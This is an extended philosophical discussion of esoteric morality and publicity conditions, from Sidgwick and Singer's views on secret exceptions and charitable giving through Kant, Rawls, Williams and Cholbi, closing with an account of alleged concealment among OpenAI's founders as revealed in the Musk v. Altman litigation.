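Parfit thinks a theory can be true even if people would do better not to believe it, and de Lazari-Radek and Singer agree. Williams, Hooker and Cholbi object to esoteric morality for different reasons.

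### The modern defence

De Lazari-Radek and Singer go further than Sidgwick, who regretted his conclusions. They argue that esoteric morality is a necessary part of consequentialism, and they defend its implications. In their view, some acts are right only if virtually nobody finds out about them. Some people know better than others what is right, or can learn it better, so different groups may need different moral instruction. A consequentialist may have to talk other people out of consequentialism, and philosophers who accept these claims perhaps shouldn't say so.

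They cite Plato's founding tale as a precedent, and another from Catholic moral theology. A Catholic medical ethics textbook advises a nurse to tell a feverish patient who asks about his temperature that it is normal today, while silently adding that it is normal for someone in his condition.

They then give an example for each of Sidgwick's four conclusions. Their example of a private recommendation is about giving to charity. To show that it may be right to teach different things to different people, they imagine an officer who trains a hand-picked anti-terrorist unit to break prisoners psychologically. He orders everyone else to treat prisoners humanely, because he can't trust them to use the methods only when necessary. They say that whether anybody could be trusted with such methods is an empirical question, and they don't answer it, so it remains unclear whether the case could ever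 arise.

In the next example, a general is dealing with a deserter who has two small children. The penalty is mandatory life imprisonment, but only one or two people whom the general trusts know what the man did. The general posts him behind the lines, has the records destroyed and orders everyone to keep quiet. The general could not do this openly, because the army would fight less well if soldiers learned that fathers of small children could desert unpunished. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think the general may be right to do it in secret.

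De Lazari-Radek and Singer's hardest case is a familiar objection to consequentialism. A surgeon is about to perform a delicate brain operation on a man whose organs would save four other patients, and nobody would suspect anything if he died on the table. They accept that she would be right to kill him if the secret were certain to hold and success would not tempt her to try it again in riskier circumstances. Real surgeons never have such certainty, so de Lazari-Radek and Singer would probably tell doctors, in private as well as in public, never to consider killing a patient who wants to live.

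In practice they want very little secrecy, and they give consequentialist reasons for openness. A society works better when its members share a moral code and trust one another to keep it. Schools teach morality in public, so they can hardly teach a secret one. Elites have found it easy to justify their own privileges, and people who act in secret cannot consult those they affect. They illustrate both problems with colonial officials who debate how to govern people without asking them, and who persuade themselves that whatever suits the empire must be best.

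They add that most people want others to be honest with them. If your friends praise your work insincerely, your wish for an honest opinion goes unmet even if you never find out. That matters to utilitarians who think well-being consists in satisfied preferences. It would not have persuaded Sidgwick, who thought that only conscious experience had ultimate value.

A morality with two sets of instructions also makes it hard to judge people. Suppose a consequentialist teaches a man never to lie, for fear that he would misjudge the exceptions, and the man then refuses to lie even to save an innocent life. De Lazari-Radek and Singer do not settle whether he acted wrongly. One could judge him by the rule his teacher gave him, or by whether he did what seemed best to him. They add only that a consequentialist should judge the act of praising or blaming him by its effects.

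They also use the doctrine to explain why consequentialism makes people uneasy. Their readers belong to the public, and the public is better off rejecting secret exceptions, so readers ought to feel that something is wrong with the surgeon's case, and a consequentialist should be glad that they do. The reply weakens the objection somewhat, because if people have good reason to raise one another to feel this horror, they would feel it whether or not the killing was wrong. But somebody who thinks that surgeons simply may not kill their patients can explain the horror just as well, and in fewer steps. The reply therefore helps only people who already have some other reason to be consequentialists.

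### How much to give

Singer himself has, or at least had, a secret of this kind. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer (1972) argued that people in rich countries were wrong not to give far more to refugees from East Bengal. His principle was that if you can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, you ought to do it. Someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in, even though it will muddy his clothes, and Singer held that the obligation to help doesn't depend on distance or on how many other people could help. At full strength, the principle requires people to keep giving until another gift would cause them and their dependants as much suffering as it would relieve.

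Peter Singer considered an argument from Sidgwick and the philosopher J. O. Urmson that a moral code should not demand too much, in case people stop complying with it at all. He called this an empirical question and doubted the danger. He wrote that what seems reasonable to people depends on what those around them do, so in a society that considers a rich man most generous for giving away 5% of his income, a call to give half will sound absurd. He thought the risk was worth taking with mass starvation at stake. He added that the argument concerned only what to require of others, not "what we ourselves ought to do".

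Thirty years later Singer was more willing to ask for less. In a passage from *One World* (2002), reprinted in the philosophy class handout *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine*, he says that if a highly demanding morality has worse results than a milder one, people ought to advocate the milder one. He cites Sidgwick for the difference between private recommendation and open advocacy. In 2010 he and de Lazari-Radek gave the example of asking people to donate 10% of their income. Many will meet that standard, and the poor may get more in total than if philosophers tell people to give away everything they can spare, because people may then decide to forget about ethics and just have fun. Singer and de Lazari-Radek would still think that they themselves ought to give more, and would say so to a friend who could manage it.

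The economist Bryan Caplan debated Singer and noticed that Singer now asked people to give roughly 10%, without explaining what had happened to his 1972 standard. Caplan suspected a noble lie. He thought Singer still believed that people must give away their surplus, but hid this because the demand put listeners off. Caplan became almost certain after a reader told him about the 2010 paper.

Walker asked Singer whether the 10% figure was a straightforward example of esoteric morality. Singer said it was, assuming that a simple, modest standard really does raise more money. He was willing to say so because anyone still listening could follow the point, and he was relying on Walker not to put it at the top of the programme. If people asked why they shouldn't give 20% or 40%, he would admit that 10% is a guideline for general use and tell them to give more. He added that he had not endorsed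 the 10% figure for some years. The sliding scale in his book *The Life You Can Save* starts well below 10% for people with little to spare and rises to a third of income for very high earners, and he thinks the very wealthy should give more than that.

Caplan's label is too strong, because "Give 10%" is a request and asserts nothing. Singer would be lying if he said "You have done all you should once you have given 10%," but Caplan and Walker do not quote him saying that. Asking for 10% still misleads by omission, because many people will assume it is their whole duty. The strategy partly depends on that assumption, since people who thought they were still doing wrong might give up. But anyone who reads Singer's philosophy can find the demanding argument, his reason for softening it and the doctrine that permits the softening, all published under his own name.

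Singer's case is also mild, because he holds himself to a stricter rule than the one he recommends, while the general and the surgeon each break a rule they want everyone else to keep. Sidgwick treated stricter rules separately and saw no conflict between them and ordinary morality. He thought a utilitarian who takes on an extra duty may recommend it to anyone in similar circumstances. The utilitarian needs to weigh the consequences only before condemning people who don't take it up, because condemning them may discourage them from following his example.

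Singer's calculation could still be wrong. In 1972 he expected a demanding standard to increase giving, but he later supposed it would drive people away. Parfit guessed that the morality with the best results might ask people in rich countries for at least a quarter of their incomes. Walker pointed out that Singer had called for a boycott of meat rather than an easier first step, and that the abolition of slavery suggests demanding campaigns can win. Singer replied that he had not found it hard to give up meat, and that abolition was a definite demand that ended the evil, whereas giving is a matter of degree with no natural place to stop. The lack of a natural stopping place is a good reason to pick some round number, but to know whether 10% raises more than 20%, Singer would need to know how donors respond to each.

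## The case that morality must be public, and the replies

Donors can look up Singer's reasons for asking people to give only 10%, but a general who hides a desertion needs his soldiers to keep believing that every deserter goes to prison. Many philosophers think something must be wrong with a morality that relies on this kind of ignorance. They express this as a publicity condition, which requires that moral or political principles still work when everyone openly knows them.

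*Rejecting the Publicity Condition* (Eggleston, 2013) separates three versions of the condition. The mildest excludes only theories that might require everyone to stop believing them, as in Parfit's story about hypnosis. A stricter version excludes any theory that might require even some people not to believe it, and so excludes Sidgwick's. The strictest, from the American political philosopher John Rawls, requires everyone to accept the principles of justice and to know that everyone else accepts them. A country whose citizens all lived by the same principle, but each thought they were the only one, would fail Rawls's condition even though nobody was wrong about morality.

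### Kant's test

Kant proposed a test for political conduct in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). Actions that affect other people's rights are wrong, he wrote, "if their maxim is incompatible with publicity". A maxim is the principle on which a person acts. Kant reasoned that if someone has to hide his maxim to avoid universal resistance, people would resist it because it threatens them all with injustice.

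In one of Kant's examples, a small state divides the territory of a larger neighbour. If the larger state's rulers announced that they annex small neighbours whenever geography makes this useful, the small states would unite against them early, or rival powers would compete for the territory. The policy works only if it stays secret, and Kant takes this as a sign that it is unjust. He does not claim that every policy that can be announced is just, since a ruler with overwhelming power has no need to hide his plans.

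Kant rejected the view, as old as Plato, that governments need myths to keep people loyal. David Luban says in *The Publicity Principle* (1996) that rejecting it required faith that ordinary citizens can think about politics without their rulers' guidance. Sidgwick did not share that faith, at least about utilitarian calculations.

The test gives some odd results. Kant used it to condemn all rebellion, because a state's founders could not write a right to revolt into its constitution without denying the ruler the power that makes him ruler. But the ruler may openly threaten rebels with death, because he is strong enough to carry out the threat. *Publicity* (2005), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that the stronger a despot is, the more of his maxims therefore seem to pass.

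The result also depends on how a person words the maxim, and Kant gives no rule for how detailed a maxim should be. "Raid the gang on Tuesday" fails because the gang would leave if police announced it, but "police may keep the dates of raids secret" passes easily. Sidgwick's doctrine likewise fails if he states it as a plan to hide certain principles from ordinary people. It may well pass if he says only that any means are acceptable if they serve the utilitarian ideal, because a rational public could regard utilitarianism as at least plausible.

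Luban suggests a repair to Kant's test, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds the repair sound. If making a maxim public would defeat its purpose, this counts against the maxim only when the people who would defeat it have, at least in part, a morally good reason. Small states that unite against a conqueror have such a reason, but gangsters who hide from the police don't. Sidgwick's case could go either way. News of his secret exceptions might do harm only because people would copy them carelessly, which would have no bearing on whether the exceptions are just. Or people might resent, perhaps fairly, that someone had decided for them what they could be trusted to know. Deciding between these requires a view about whether people have a right to the truth, which Kant's test cannot supply. The test is still useful because it makes anyone who wants to hide a principle work out who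 would object and why.

### Rawls's condition, and whether any theory meets it

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagines people choosing the principles that will govern their society, on the understanding that everyone will know them. He admits that this publicity condition doesn't follow from the meaning of "morality". He says only that it seems reasonable to him and that the theory containing it has to justify it. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler replied that a consequentialist can simply say it doesn't seem reasonable to her.

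Rawls's writings also contain three arguments that give his condition more support. First, citizens can't freely identify with rules whose justification they don't understand. Second, citizens who can see one another upholding fair terms enjoy a kind of friendship that they would otherwise lose, much as players in an orchestra would lose something if they couldn't hear one another. Third, people are more likely to support institutions that they can see are just. A consequentialist can accept all three. She can count freedom and friendship among the things that make lives go well and still think that a few secrets do more good than harm. The third argument is about effects, so it fits her way of reasoning, but it shows only that openness is usually the best policy, which Sidgwick also thought. Rawls himself listed utilitarianism among the theories his imagined choosers might adopt, so he evidently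 thought that a society could be openly utilitarian.

Eggleston's first argument against making publicity a condition on moral theories at all, which he shares with Peter Railton and David Brink, is that it begs the question. Consequentialists judge teaching or publishing a moral theory by its effects, like any other act, and the condition exempts these acts without justification.

His second argument is that almost every moral theory fails even the mildest version. Suppose a man can avert a disaster only by an act that also makes everyone in his society stop believing the moral theory he is acting on. Any theory that requires people to prevent disasters when they easily can will require that act, even though it ends belief in the theory. Ordinary morality includes such a requirement, so it fails. Kant's theory also fails, because it would forbid a lie even if only that lie could keep people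 believing in it. The only theories that always pass are those that rank their own survival above everything else, including innocent lives, and no theory that philosophers take seriously does that.

Cholbi replies that people can knowingly set a theory aside in an emergency while still believing it, just as a constitution may let a president suspend some of its provisions. But in Eggleston's example people stop believing the theory, so this reply does not address it. A better reply is that Eggleston needs such a choice only to be possible, and he admits that it would hardly ever arise. He has shown that publicity cannot be an absolute condition, but a theory's need for secrecy in ordinary life may still count heavily against it. Sidgwick's secrets depend on everyday facts, such as people's readiness to copy an exception that suits them, so a strong presumption in favour of publicity would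 count against his view.

### Williams and Government House

In their introduction to *Utilitarianism and Beyond* (1982), Amartya Sen and Bernard Williams used the term "Government House utilitarianism", after the governor's official residence in a British colony, for a utilitarianism in which an elite runs a society whose majority may not share its beliefs. The elite knows the purpose of the rules, while everyone else just follows them. Williams returned to this criticism in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), where he remarked that the division between theorists and other people suited utilitarianism's connections with colonialism.

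Williams objected both to the governor's snobbery and to how he treats people's moral beliefs. The people sincerely think that breaking a promise is wrong, while the governor sees their conviction as a useful device that he would replace if he found a better one. When they argue with him about right and wrong, he considers the effects of their beliefs and not whether they might be correct. Williams saw the same problem when one person played both parts, as in Hare's two levels of moral thinking. Such a person would have to value loyalty for its own sake when among friends and then, when reflecting, regard it as a useful habit.

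He also gave a shorter argument. If utilitarianism is true, it is probably better that people not believe it. If it is false, it is certainly better that they not believe it. So either way, it is better that people not believe it. Eggleston replies that "better" means different things in the two premises. In the first, it means that disbelief has better effects, and in the second, that people should not believe what is false. Neither sense makes both premises true, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

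The colonial picture does fit Sidgwick himself. Schultz (2007), in *Mill and Sidgwick, Imperialism and Racism*, argues that both Mill and Sidgwick count as racist on some plausible understandings of the word, and places Sidgwick in the movement that led to late Victorian imperialism. In *The Elements of Politics*, Sidgwick wrote that one benefit of conquest was the justifiable pride cultivated people could feel in governing others well and spreading civilisation. Someone with this view would find it easy to imagine an enlightened few managing everybody else.

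Sidgwick's argument for secrecy does not depend on empire. The enlightened utilitarian in *Methods of Ethics* may hold no office and have authority over nobody. Utilitarians also did not always side with colonial governors. After Edward Eyre, the governor of Jamaica, crushed a rebellion in 1865 and his forces killed 439 people, Mill chaired the committee that tried to bring Eyre to justice. Sidgwick's imperialism is a good reason to distrust his idea of who counted as enlightened, but his argument for secrecy has to be judged separately.

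Williams's charge is stronger as a complaint about power. Philip Pettit, a political philosopher in the republican tradition, says that one person dominates another if he can interfere arbitrarily in the other's life, even if he never does. A group that secretly decides what everyone else will believe about morality seems a clear example. Eggleston replies that, on Pettit's own account, power is not arbitrary when it serves people's common interests, and a secret morality might serve them. This reply overlooks Pettit's requirement that those in power be *forced* to serve interests that people would openly claim as their own. People can't easily force their rulers to do this if they don't know what principle the rulers act on.

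Eggleston's other reply is better. Pettit would let a state tolerate some domination if that reduced domination overall, so he could not forbid every secret morality. But a governor who relied on this would have to show that his secrecy made people less subject to arbitrary power, and it is hard to think of one who could. The charge is therefore almost as strong as before against anyone who governs or has comparable power. It is much weaker against a private person who secretly breaks one promise to do some good, because she isn't managing anyone.

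### Whether a secret morality is a morality

Some philosophers say that Sidgwick's doctrine is not a morality. Kurt Baier called "esoteric morality" a contradiction in terms because he thought a code that its members hide from outsiders can at best be a religion. Bernard Gert thought almost everyone would agree that a person who adopts a morality must propose that everyone adopt it, so that all the people it judges can understand what it forbids and allows.

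Scheffler points out that even if morality were public by definition, the disagreement would return under another name, as a choice between consequentialist principles and moral ones. De Lazari-Radek and Singer say that whether to publish a principle is itself a question about what to do, which a definition cannot answer.

Hooker, a rule-consequentialist, starts from blame instead. He judges acts by the rules that would do the most good if nearly everyone accepted them. According to *Publicity in morality*, he accepts that such rules must be suitable for teaching to children and for justifying one's conduct to others. In *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules* (2016), he uses de Lazari-Radek and Singer's concession that it is hard to see what good could come of blaming someone for following the best procedure for making decisions. People ordinarily think that blame goes with wrongdoing,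 so if the best public rules settle who deserves blame, they presumably also settle which acts are wrong. In that case, no act that those rules forbid could secretly be right.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer agree with Sidgwick that the public should sometimes condemn a person who was right to break a rule in secret, so they have to loosen the connection between wrongness and blame. They still say that a person ought to reproach himself when he has done wrong. Hooker replies that they cannot consistently hold this. He imagines himself paralysed on his deathbed, unable to act or communicate, and realising that he has mostly failed to do the most good. Reproaching himself would only make his last days more miserable, so on their theory he should not do it.

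De Lazari-Radek and Singer could still say that "wrong" just means what a person has decisive reason not to do. Hooker replies that someone choosing between two flavours of sorbet, when the choice affects nobody else, has decisive reason not to take the one he likes less, but taking it would not be immoral. Hooker is right about the word, but they could give it up and still ask whether their surgeon has more reason to kill her patient than to spare him. Hooker's argument has the same weakness as Baier's, though to a lesser degree, because it also shows how much of ordinary guilt and blame a defender of secret morality has to give up.

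De Lazari-Radek and Singer borrow from Margaret Little the example of a world with one genius and a million people who can follow only the simplest rules. The best public rules for that world would suit the million, and it seems absurd to hold the genius to them. Hooker concedes that a single code for everyone is less compelling there, and says that he is writing for people of broadly similar intelligence. The example helps the esoteric moralist only if some people really are that much more intelligent than the rest. People more often differ in knowledge or position, and a public code can allow for those differences. For example, everyone can know that doctors keep confidences and that judges do not discuss their cases over dinner.

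### Deception, paternalism and manipulation

A critic can also drop the argument about definitions and say that a secret morality makes people do wrong. Parfit remarked that anyone who thinks deception is wrong may think deception about morality is especially wrong. Other philosophers call such secrecy paternalistic or elitist, because insiders decide what everyone else can handle.

Piper (1978), in *Utility, Publicity and Manipulation*, begins with how adults treat children. They simplify the facts, choose what a child sees and hears, and sometimes dissemble, and they are right to because this helps the child grow into an adult who can cope with what they kept back. Sidgwick's enlightened utilitarian treats other adults similarly, but those adults have no prospect of outgrowing this treatment. Sidgwick said secrecy would be unnecessary if everyone were an enlightened utilitarian. Piper asks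 how a society could ever reach that state when each utilitarian in it expects to do harm by spreading his convictions.

She also points out that a utilitarian who relies on secrecy must either hide his deepest convictions from his friends or do without close friends. People who know him well will learn that he keeps rules only when this does the most good. They can then work out when he will break one, and the breach is no longer secret.

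Consequentialists reply that none of these things is always wrong. Deceiving people usually harms them, and so does deciding for them what they can bear, but either is right when it prevents something worse. Most people already think this about ordinary lies. Hardly anyone would blame you for lying to a murderer about where his intended victim is hiding, although Kant notoriously would. Consequentialists judge a lie about morality by its effects, like any other lie.

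Kantians answer that moral principles must be ones that each person can justify to everyone else, and nobody can do that with someone he is deceiving about morality itself. Eggleston accepts that a strict Kantian may hold this view whatever the consequences, but doubts that many others who like the idea of publicity would do so. He also notes that some Kantians relax their demands when conditions are bad enough.

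The consequentialist's reply shows that she isn't contradicting herself, but she is too quick to treat a lie about morality like any other lie. Someone who believes a false train timetable misses a train and discovers the mistake. False moral beliefs affect every decision a person makes, including his judgments about whether anyone has wronged him, so they may keep him from objecting to the deception itself. The error therefore spreads further, lasts longer and is harder to correct. Because these are all consequences, her own standard gives her reason to be warier of deceiving people about morality than about most other things.

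### Burdens that only their bearers can weigh

Cholbi thinks consequentialists can answer every objection so far, as well as one about evidence. W. K. Clifford, a Victorian mathematician and philosopher, held that it is always wrong to push away evidence that bears on a belief. Cholbi extends this duty to evidence that bears on other people's beliefs, and insiders clearly violate it when they keep outsiders from learning why consequentialism might be true. But moral duties often override the pursuit of evidence. Respect for privacy, for instance, may forbid you to read a neighbour's diary even if it would settle a question about him. A consequentialist will say that the benefits of secrecy override it too.

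Cholbi's own objection is also about evidence, specifically evidence about a theory's burdens. A moral theory, together with the facts, implies that some people should carry burdens and others receive benefits. If the burdens can't be justified, that counts against the theory, as a failed prediction counts against a theory in science. It would not help to reply that the burdens come from applying the theory and are not part of it, because people who complain that a morality is too demanding are also complaining about what happens when someone applies it. So anyone who claims that a moral theory is justified has to know whether its burdens can be justified to the people who would carry them.

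He argues that nobody can know this without hearing from those people. How heavy a burden is depends partly on how it feels, and the person carrying it is best placed to say. People also cannot understand some experiences without having them. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued that childless people cannot properly judge what becoming a parent would be worth to them, however many parents they talk to. Cholbi lists other examples, such as watching a companion die in combat, being the first in a family to go to college, and living under the casual surveillance of a historically persecuted group. Even a perfectly impartial theorist who has had none of these experiences can lack the evidence to judge how much of a burden they are.

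People can be mistaken about their own burdens. Dickens's Scrooge thinks ordinary morality is too demanding of him and overlooks how much he demands of his clerk. People also misjudge past experiences because they rate them largely by their most intense moment and their end. Cholbi therefore starts from people's own reports, which a theorist may overrule only with reasons.

An insider could agree to all this and still keep his theory secret. He could ask people how much each rule burdens them and adjust the theory until they found the burdens reasonable. Cholbi replies that people's rejection of a burden doesn't show which part of the theory to change. The insider might revise his view of what makes a life go well, or ask people to do enough good instead of the most good. People may have opinions about that choice too, and some might accept a heavy burden if they found the theory convincing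 in other ways. The insider has already relied on their judgement about the burden, so he can ignore their judgement about the rest only by insisting that it is unreasonable. He can hardly know that before he hears it, so he has to present the whole theory to them.

None of this assumes that consequentialism is false, and an open discussion might end with everyone choosing it. Cholbi argues that insiders who hear nobody else are short of evidence, which consequentialists need as much as anyone. He doesn't rely on a right to be heard, which a consequentialist could dismiss as part of someone else's moral theory. He also argues that discussion can have rules, in reply to the worry that making it public would hand morality over to popular prejudice. He borrows a model from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in which participants must give reasons and settle questions only by the better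 argument.

Cholbi says that everyone subject to a moral theory must be consulted. But if the problem is a lack of evidence, a sample could provide enough. The general could ask retired soldiers how they feel about secret exceptions, and keep the secret from those still serving. To defend his requirement, Cholbi would have to show that people differ too much for a sample to work, or else rely on the moral claim that each person is owed a hearing, a claim he set out to avoid relying on.

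The other place is the step from the burdens to the whole theory. Doctors testing a drug can learn from patients how bad a side effect is without telling them whether they received the drug or a dummy pill. But those patients know that they are in a trial. This matters because people who don't know the reason for a burden can report how much it hurts but can't say whether it is acceptable. Plato's farmer may be content with his place because he thinks a god put bronze in his soul, but that is no evidence that he would accept the same place for the rulers' real reasons.

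So Cholbi has shown that anyone who keeps a morality secret for other people's good is claiming to know that the arrangement is worth the burdens it places on them. An insider does not know that if she has never asked any of those people, or anyone much like them, about the real arrangement. This does not mean that insiders must reveal everything to everyone. But a consequentialist will find this objection the hardest to dismiss, because it appeals only to knowledge that she already needs.

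### What officials may calculate, and what they may hide

The political philosopher Robert Goodin took Williams's insult as the title of a defence, *Government house utilitarianism* (Goodin, 1995), in which he sorts utilitarian theories by who should do the calculating. Goodin thinks utilitarianism suits public officials much better than the private person critics usually picture, who is wondering whether to break a promise to a friend. Officials make decisions for large numbers of strangers, whom they know mostly as statistics, and people expect them to be impartial in a way nobody expects of a friend.

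The colonial picture combines utilitarian calculation with secrecy, but officials can do the first without the second. A health ministry, for example, can decide how much it will spend to prevent one death, publish the figure and defend it in parliament. Government House is offensive because the governor hides his reasons, and someone who objects to that need not object to utilitarian officials.

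In *Government House Moral Theory*, Kogelmann (2021) concludes that a blanket ban on officials giving false rationales for their policies lacks a compelling justification. Under such a ban, a utilitarian official could not present her policy as if it rested on some other moral theory. Kogelmann found that the ban's supporters had offered little argument for it. He tried to construct arguments for it from Williams's work, but none succeeded.

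Kogelmann's result gives officials less freedom than it might seem to. He was testing a ban with no exceptions, so a strong presumption against false rationales could survive. Cholbi's argument does not come from Williams, and it does not claim that hiding a rationale is always wrong. An official who misstates her reasons also usually leaves the policy and its costs visible, so citizens can still attack it on other grounds. They cannot attack a secret exception made by Sidgwick's utilitarian, because nobody else knows about it.

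### Secrecy under a public rule

Sometimes openness would ruin a policy that most people want. The political theorist Dennis Thompson calls this a dilemma for democracy, because citizens cannot hold anyone to account for a policy they cannot see. He and others answer that open secrecy, in which people admit they are withholding something, can be legitimate if the public has been free to debate the rule behind it.

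Sissela Bok applied the idea to deception in her book *Lying* (1978). She thought that a democratic government may use only those deceptive practices that people can openly debate and agree to in advance. Unmarked police cars are her example. Drivers know that some police cars are unmarked, and the practice still works. A driver ticketed by one for speeding could have argued against the practice beforehand, and has no grounds to complain that the police tricked him.

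In *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson relied on a distinction between shallow and deep secrets. A secret is shallow if people know that someone is keeping something from them but don't know what. It is deep if they don't know that there is anything to find out. Citizens can ask about a shallow secret and vote against the people who keep it, but they can do neither with a deep one. In a later article, Thompson wrote that a government may keep a policy secret only if it decides to do so in a process that is not itself secret.

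The secret ballot is the most familiar case. Victorian Britain argued about it for decades. John Stuart Mill opposed it because he thought a vote is a public trust, which people should exercise where others can see and criticise them. His father, James Mill, saw no drawback in secrecy. Jeremy Bentham saw some, but thought secrecy generally suited elections because it protected voters from pressure by the powerful. Parliament introduced the secret ballot in 1872. Everyone now knows that votes are secret, and knowing this doesn't spoil the system. A country could return to open voting if John Stuart Mill's arguments persuaded enough people.

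Some secrets are harder to keep under a public rule, because admitting that they exist gives them away. An American agency that receives a request for a document may refuse to confirm or deny having it. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the ship the CIA used to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. It comes close to a deep secret, but everyone can know that agencies sometimes answer this way, and why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the practice can pass Kant's test, as long as the public has discussed the permissible grounds for refusal and there are checks on their use.

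Sidgwick's utilitarian cannot use this defence, because he wants to hide the rule as well as the exceptions. He could in principle propose a rule that people may make secret exceptions to ordinary morality whenever this would do the most good, but if the public adopted it, ordinary honesty would suffer just as he feared. The defence works much better for doctors, juries and diplomats, who need to hide particular facts but can tell everyone which kinds of fact they hide.

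A public rule permitting concealment protects people only if it says what kind of thing officials may withhold, from whom and for how long. Suppose that the real purpose of a country's courts is to keep the peace, and that people accept verdicts more readily when they think the purpose is justice. The courts could hardly announce this and keep people's confidence. They could more safely endorse a general rule that institutions may hide one legitimate aim behind another when this works best. A legislature might even debate and pass such a rule, and citizens would still know little more about what the courts were doing. Even a specific rule needs someone to check that the secrets fit it. Since the public cannot see the secrets, this has to be someone who can, and who does not answer to the people keeping them.

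## What AI safety insiders have hidden, and what is only alleged

Outsiders can rarely prove from public statements that an insider is hiding something, because sincere and insincere statements look much the same. They need private evidence, such as an email or a diary, or a witness who was in the room. Lawsuits often bring out such evidence, and the best-documented case of AI insiders keeping an aim to themselves comes from a dispute between the founders of OpenAI.

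### Why OpenAI was open

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory that promised to share its research. Its founders included Sam Altman, now its chief executive, Greg Brockman, now its president, Ilya Sutskever, who became its chief scientist, and Elon Musk, its main early donor. Musk later sued, and the case and OpenAI's replies to it made many of the founders' emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* compiles them in order.

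On 2 January 2016 someone who had seen Musk praise open-source AI in interviews emailed him to warn that it might make the world less safe. The email linked to Scott Alexander's blog post *Should AI Be Open?*, and Musk forwarded it to his co-founders. Sutskever summarised the worry for them. If an AI system could go very quickly from modest abilities to overwhelming ones (a "hard takeoff"), and a safe system were harder to build than an unsafe one, a laboratory that published everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous, with enough computers, to build the unsafe one.

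Sutskever agreed, writing that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but "it's totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the short and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

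OpenAI's founders did not try hard to hide that its openness might end. In June 2015 Altman proposed an "ongoing conversation" about which work to publish. That November he planned bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity, and he wanted the researchers' employment contracts to mention the rule. In March 2016 a fact checker from Wired asked Brockman whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Brockman drafted an answer, which Musk approved, saying that this was best in the short term but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately.

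The recruitment motive is more awkward, because OpenAI was asking recruits to make a sacrifice. In his draft of the launch announcement, Altman warned them that the pay was lower than others would offer, and said he hoped the goal and the structure would matter more to them. According to one of Brockman's emails, a member of the team had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI laboratory, while OpenAI's first offers to its founding staff were for $175,000. A researcher who took the smaller salary to do open science would have wanted to know that one of his bosses valued the openness partly as a way to recruit him, and expected it to end.

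The email is excellent evidence of what Sutskever thought and of what Musk was content with, but not of what any recruit believed. Nothing in it amounts to a lie, but if some recruits took the openness to be permanent, and the founders could have foreseen it, the founders misled them by omission.

OpenAI (2024) published the exchange that March, in a post that listed Sutskever among its authors, to show that Musk had always understood that the mission did not require OpenAI to give away its most advanced systems. The body of the post cuts the quotation off just before the recruitment clause, although the company released the full email. TheWrap's *After Elon Musk's Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* focused on the missing words and concluded that openness had been mostly a recruiting tactic. That goes too far, because Sutskever gave hiring as a reason to share everything for the time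 being and never said it was the only one. OpenAI's reading is fair as an answer to Musk, who was on the email, but not as an answer to a researcher who joined in 2016 and was not on it.

### What the trial added

Musk's case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. He alleged that Altman and Brockman had obtained $38 million in donations from him by promising to build a nonprofit, then created a company to enrich themselves. According to Reuters' *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print' about OpenAI becoming for-profit* (2026), OpenAI's lawyer questioned him about emails in which the other founders discussed closing the source or making money from it, and about a plan for a for-profit arm that Altman had forwarded in August 2017. Musk said that he had read only the plan's headline and that Altman had reassured him. In *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024), OpenAI said that Musk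 had agreed in the summer of 2017 that a for-profit was the next step, and that the talks failed because he demanded majority ownership and absolute control.

The most damaging evidence came from Brockman's private notes. In September 2017, according to Fortune (2026), he wrote that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon", and asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. Two months later he and Altman met Musk and gave him assurances about OpenAI's future. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* quotes a note from about that time. Brockman wrote that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit and did not want to say it. He went on: "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.)

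Musk's lawyer called this evidence of "knowingly false assurances". *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit* (Yuan, 2026) reports that Brockman told the jury he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. His note fits either account. Someone planning to deceive a donor might write it, and so might someone looking for wording that would not turn out to be false. Whether Brockman lied depends on what he went on to say to Musk and what he believed when he said it, because a founder who sincerely promises to keep a nonprofit and changes his mind three months later has broken a promise without lying.

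The court never decided whether Musk had been told the truth. According to Bennett and Holmes, the jury found that he had sued too late. KTVU's *Live updates* adds that the jury was only advisory, and that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* concludes that the central question about OpenAI's mission remains open.

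The trial also produced accusations of concealment inside the company. OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying that he was not consistently candid with it, but he returned within days. *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, testified that he had spent about a year collecting evidence for the board of a "consistent pattern of lying". *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports testimony by Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models for safety. The lawyers had not, and when asked whether she thought Altman was telling the truth, Murati said no.

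If Murati is right, this is the clearest lie in any of these cases, and it was about a safety check. The only evidence is her sworn account of a conversation. She and Sutskever both now run rival laboratories, so neither is a neutral witness, though both would have taken a serious risk by lying under oath.

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a pause in the development of giant AI models, at about the time he was incorporating his own AI company, xAI. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* reports that OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not disclosed xAI, and that Musk called the letter "just an open, non-binding letter" that hundreds of others had signed. His answer did not address the omission. Readers of the letter would surely have wanted to know that one of its most famous signatories was starting an AI company.

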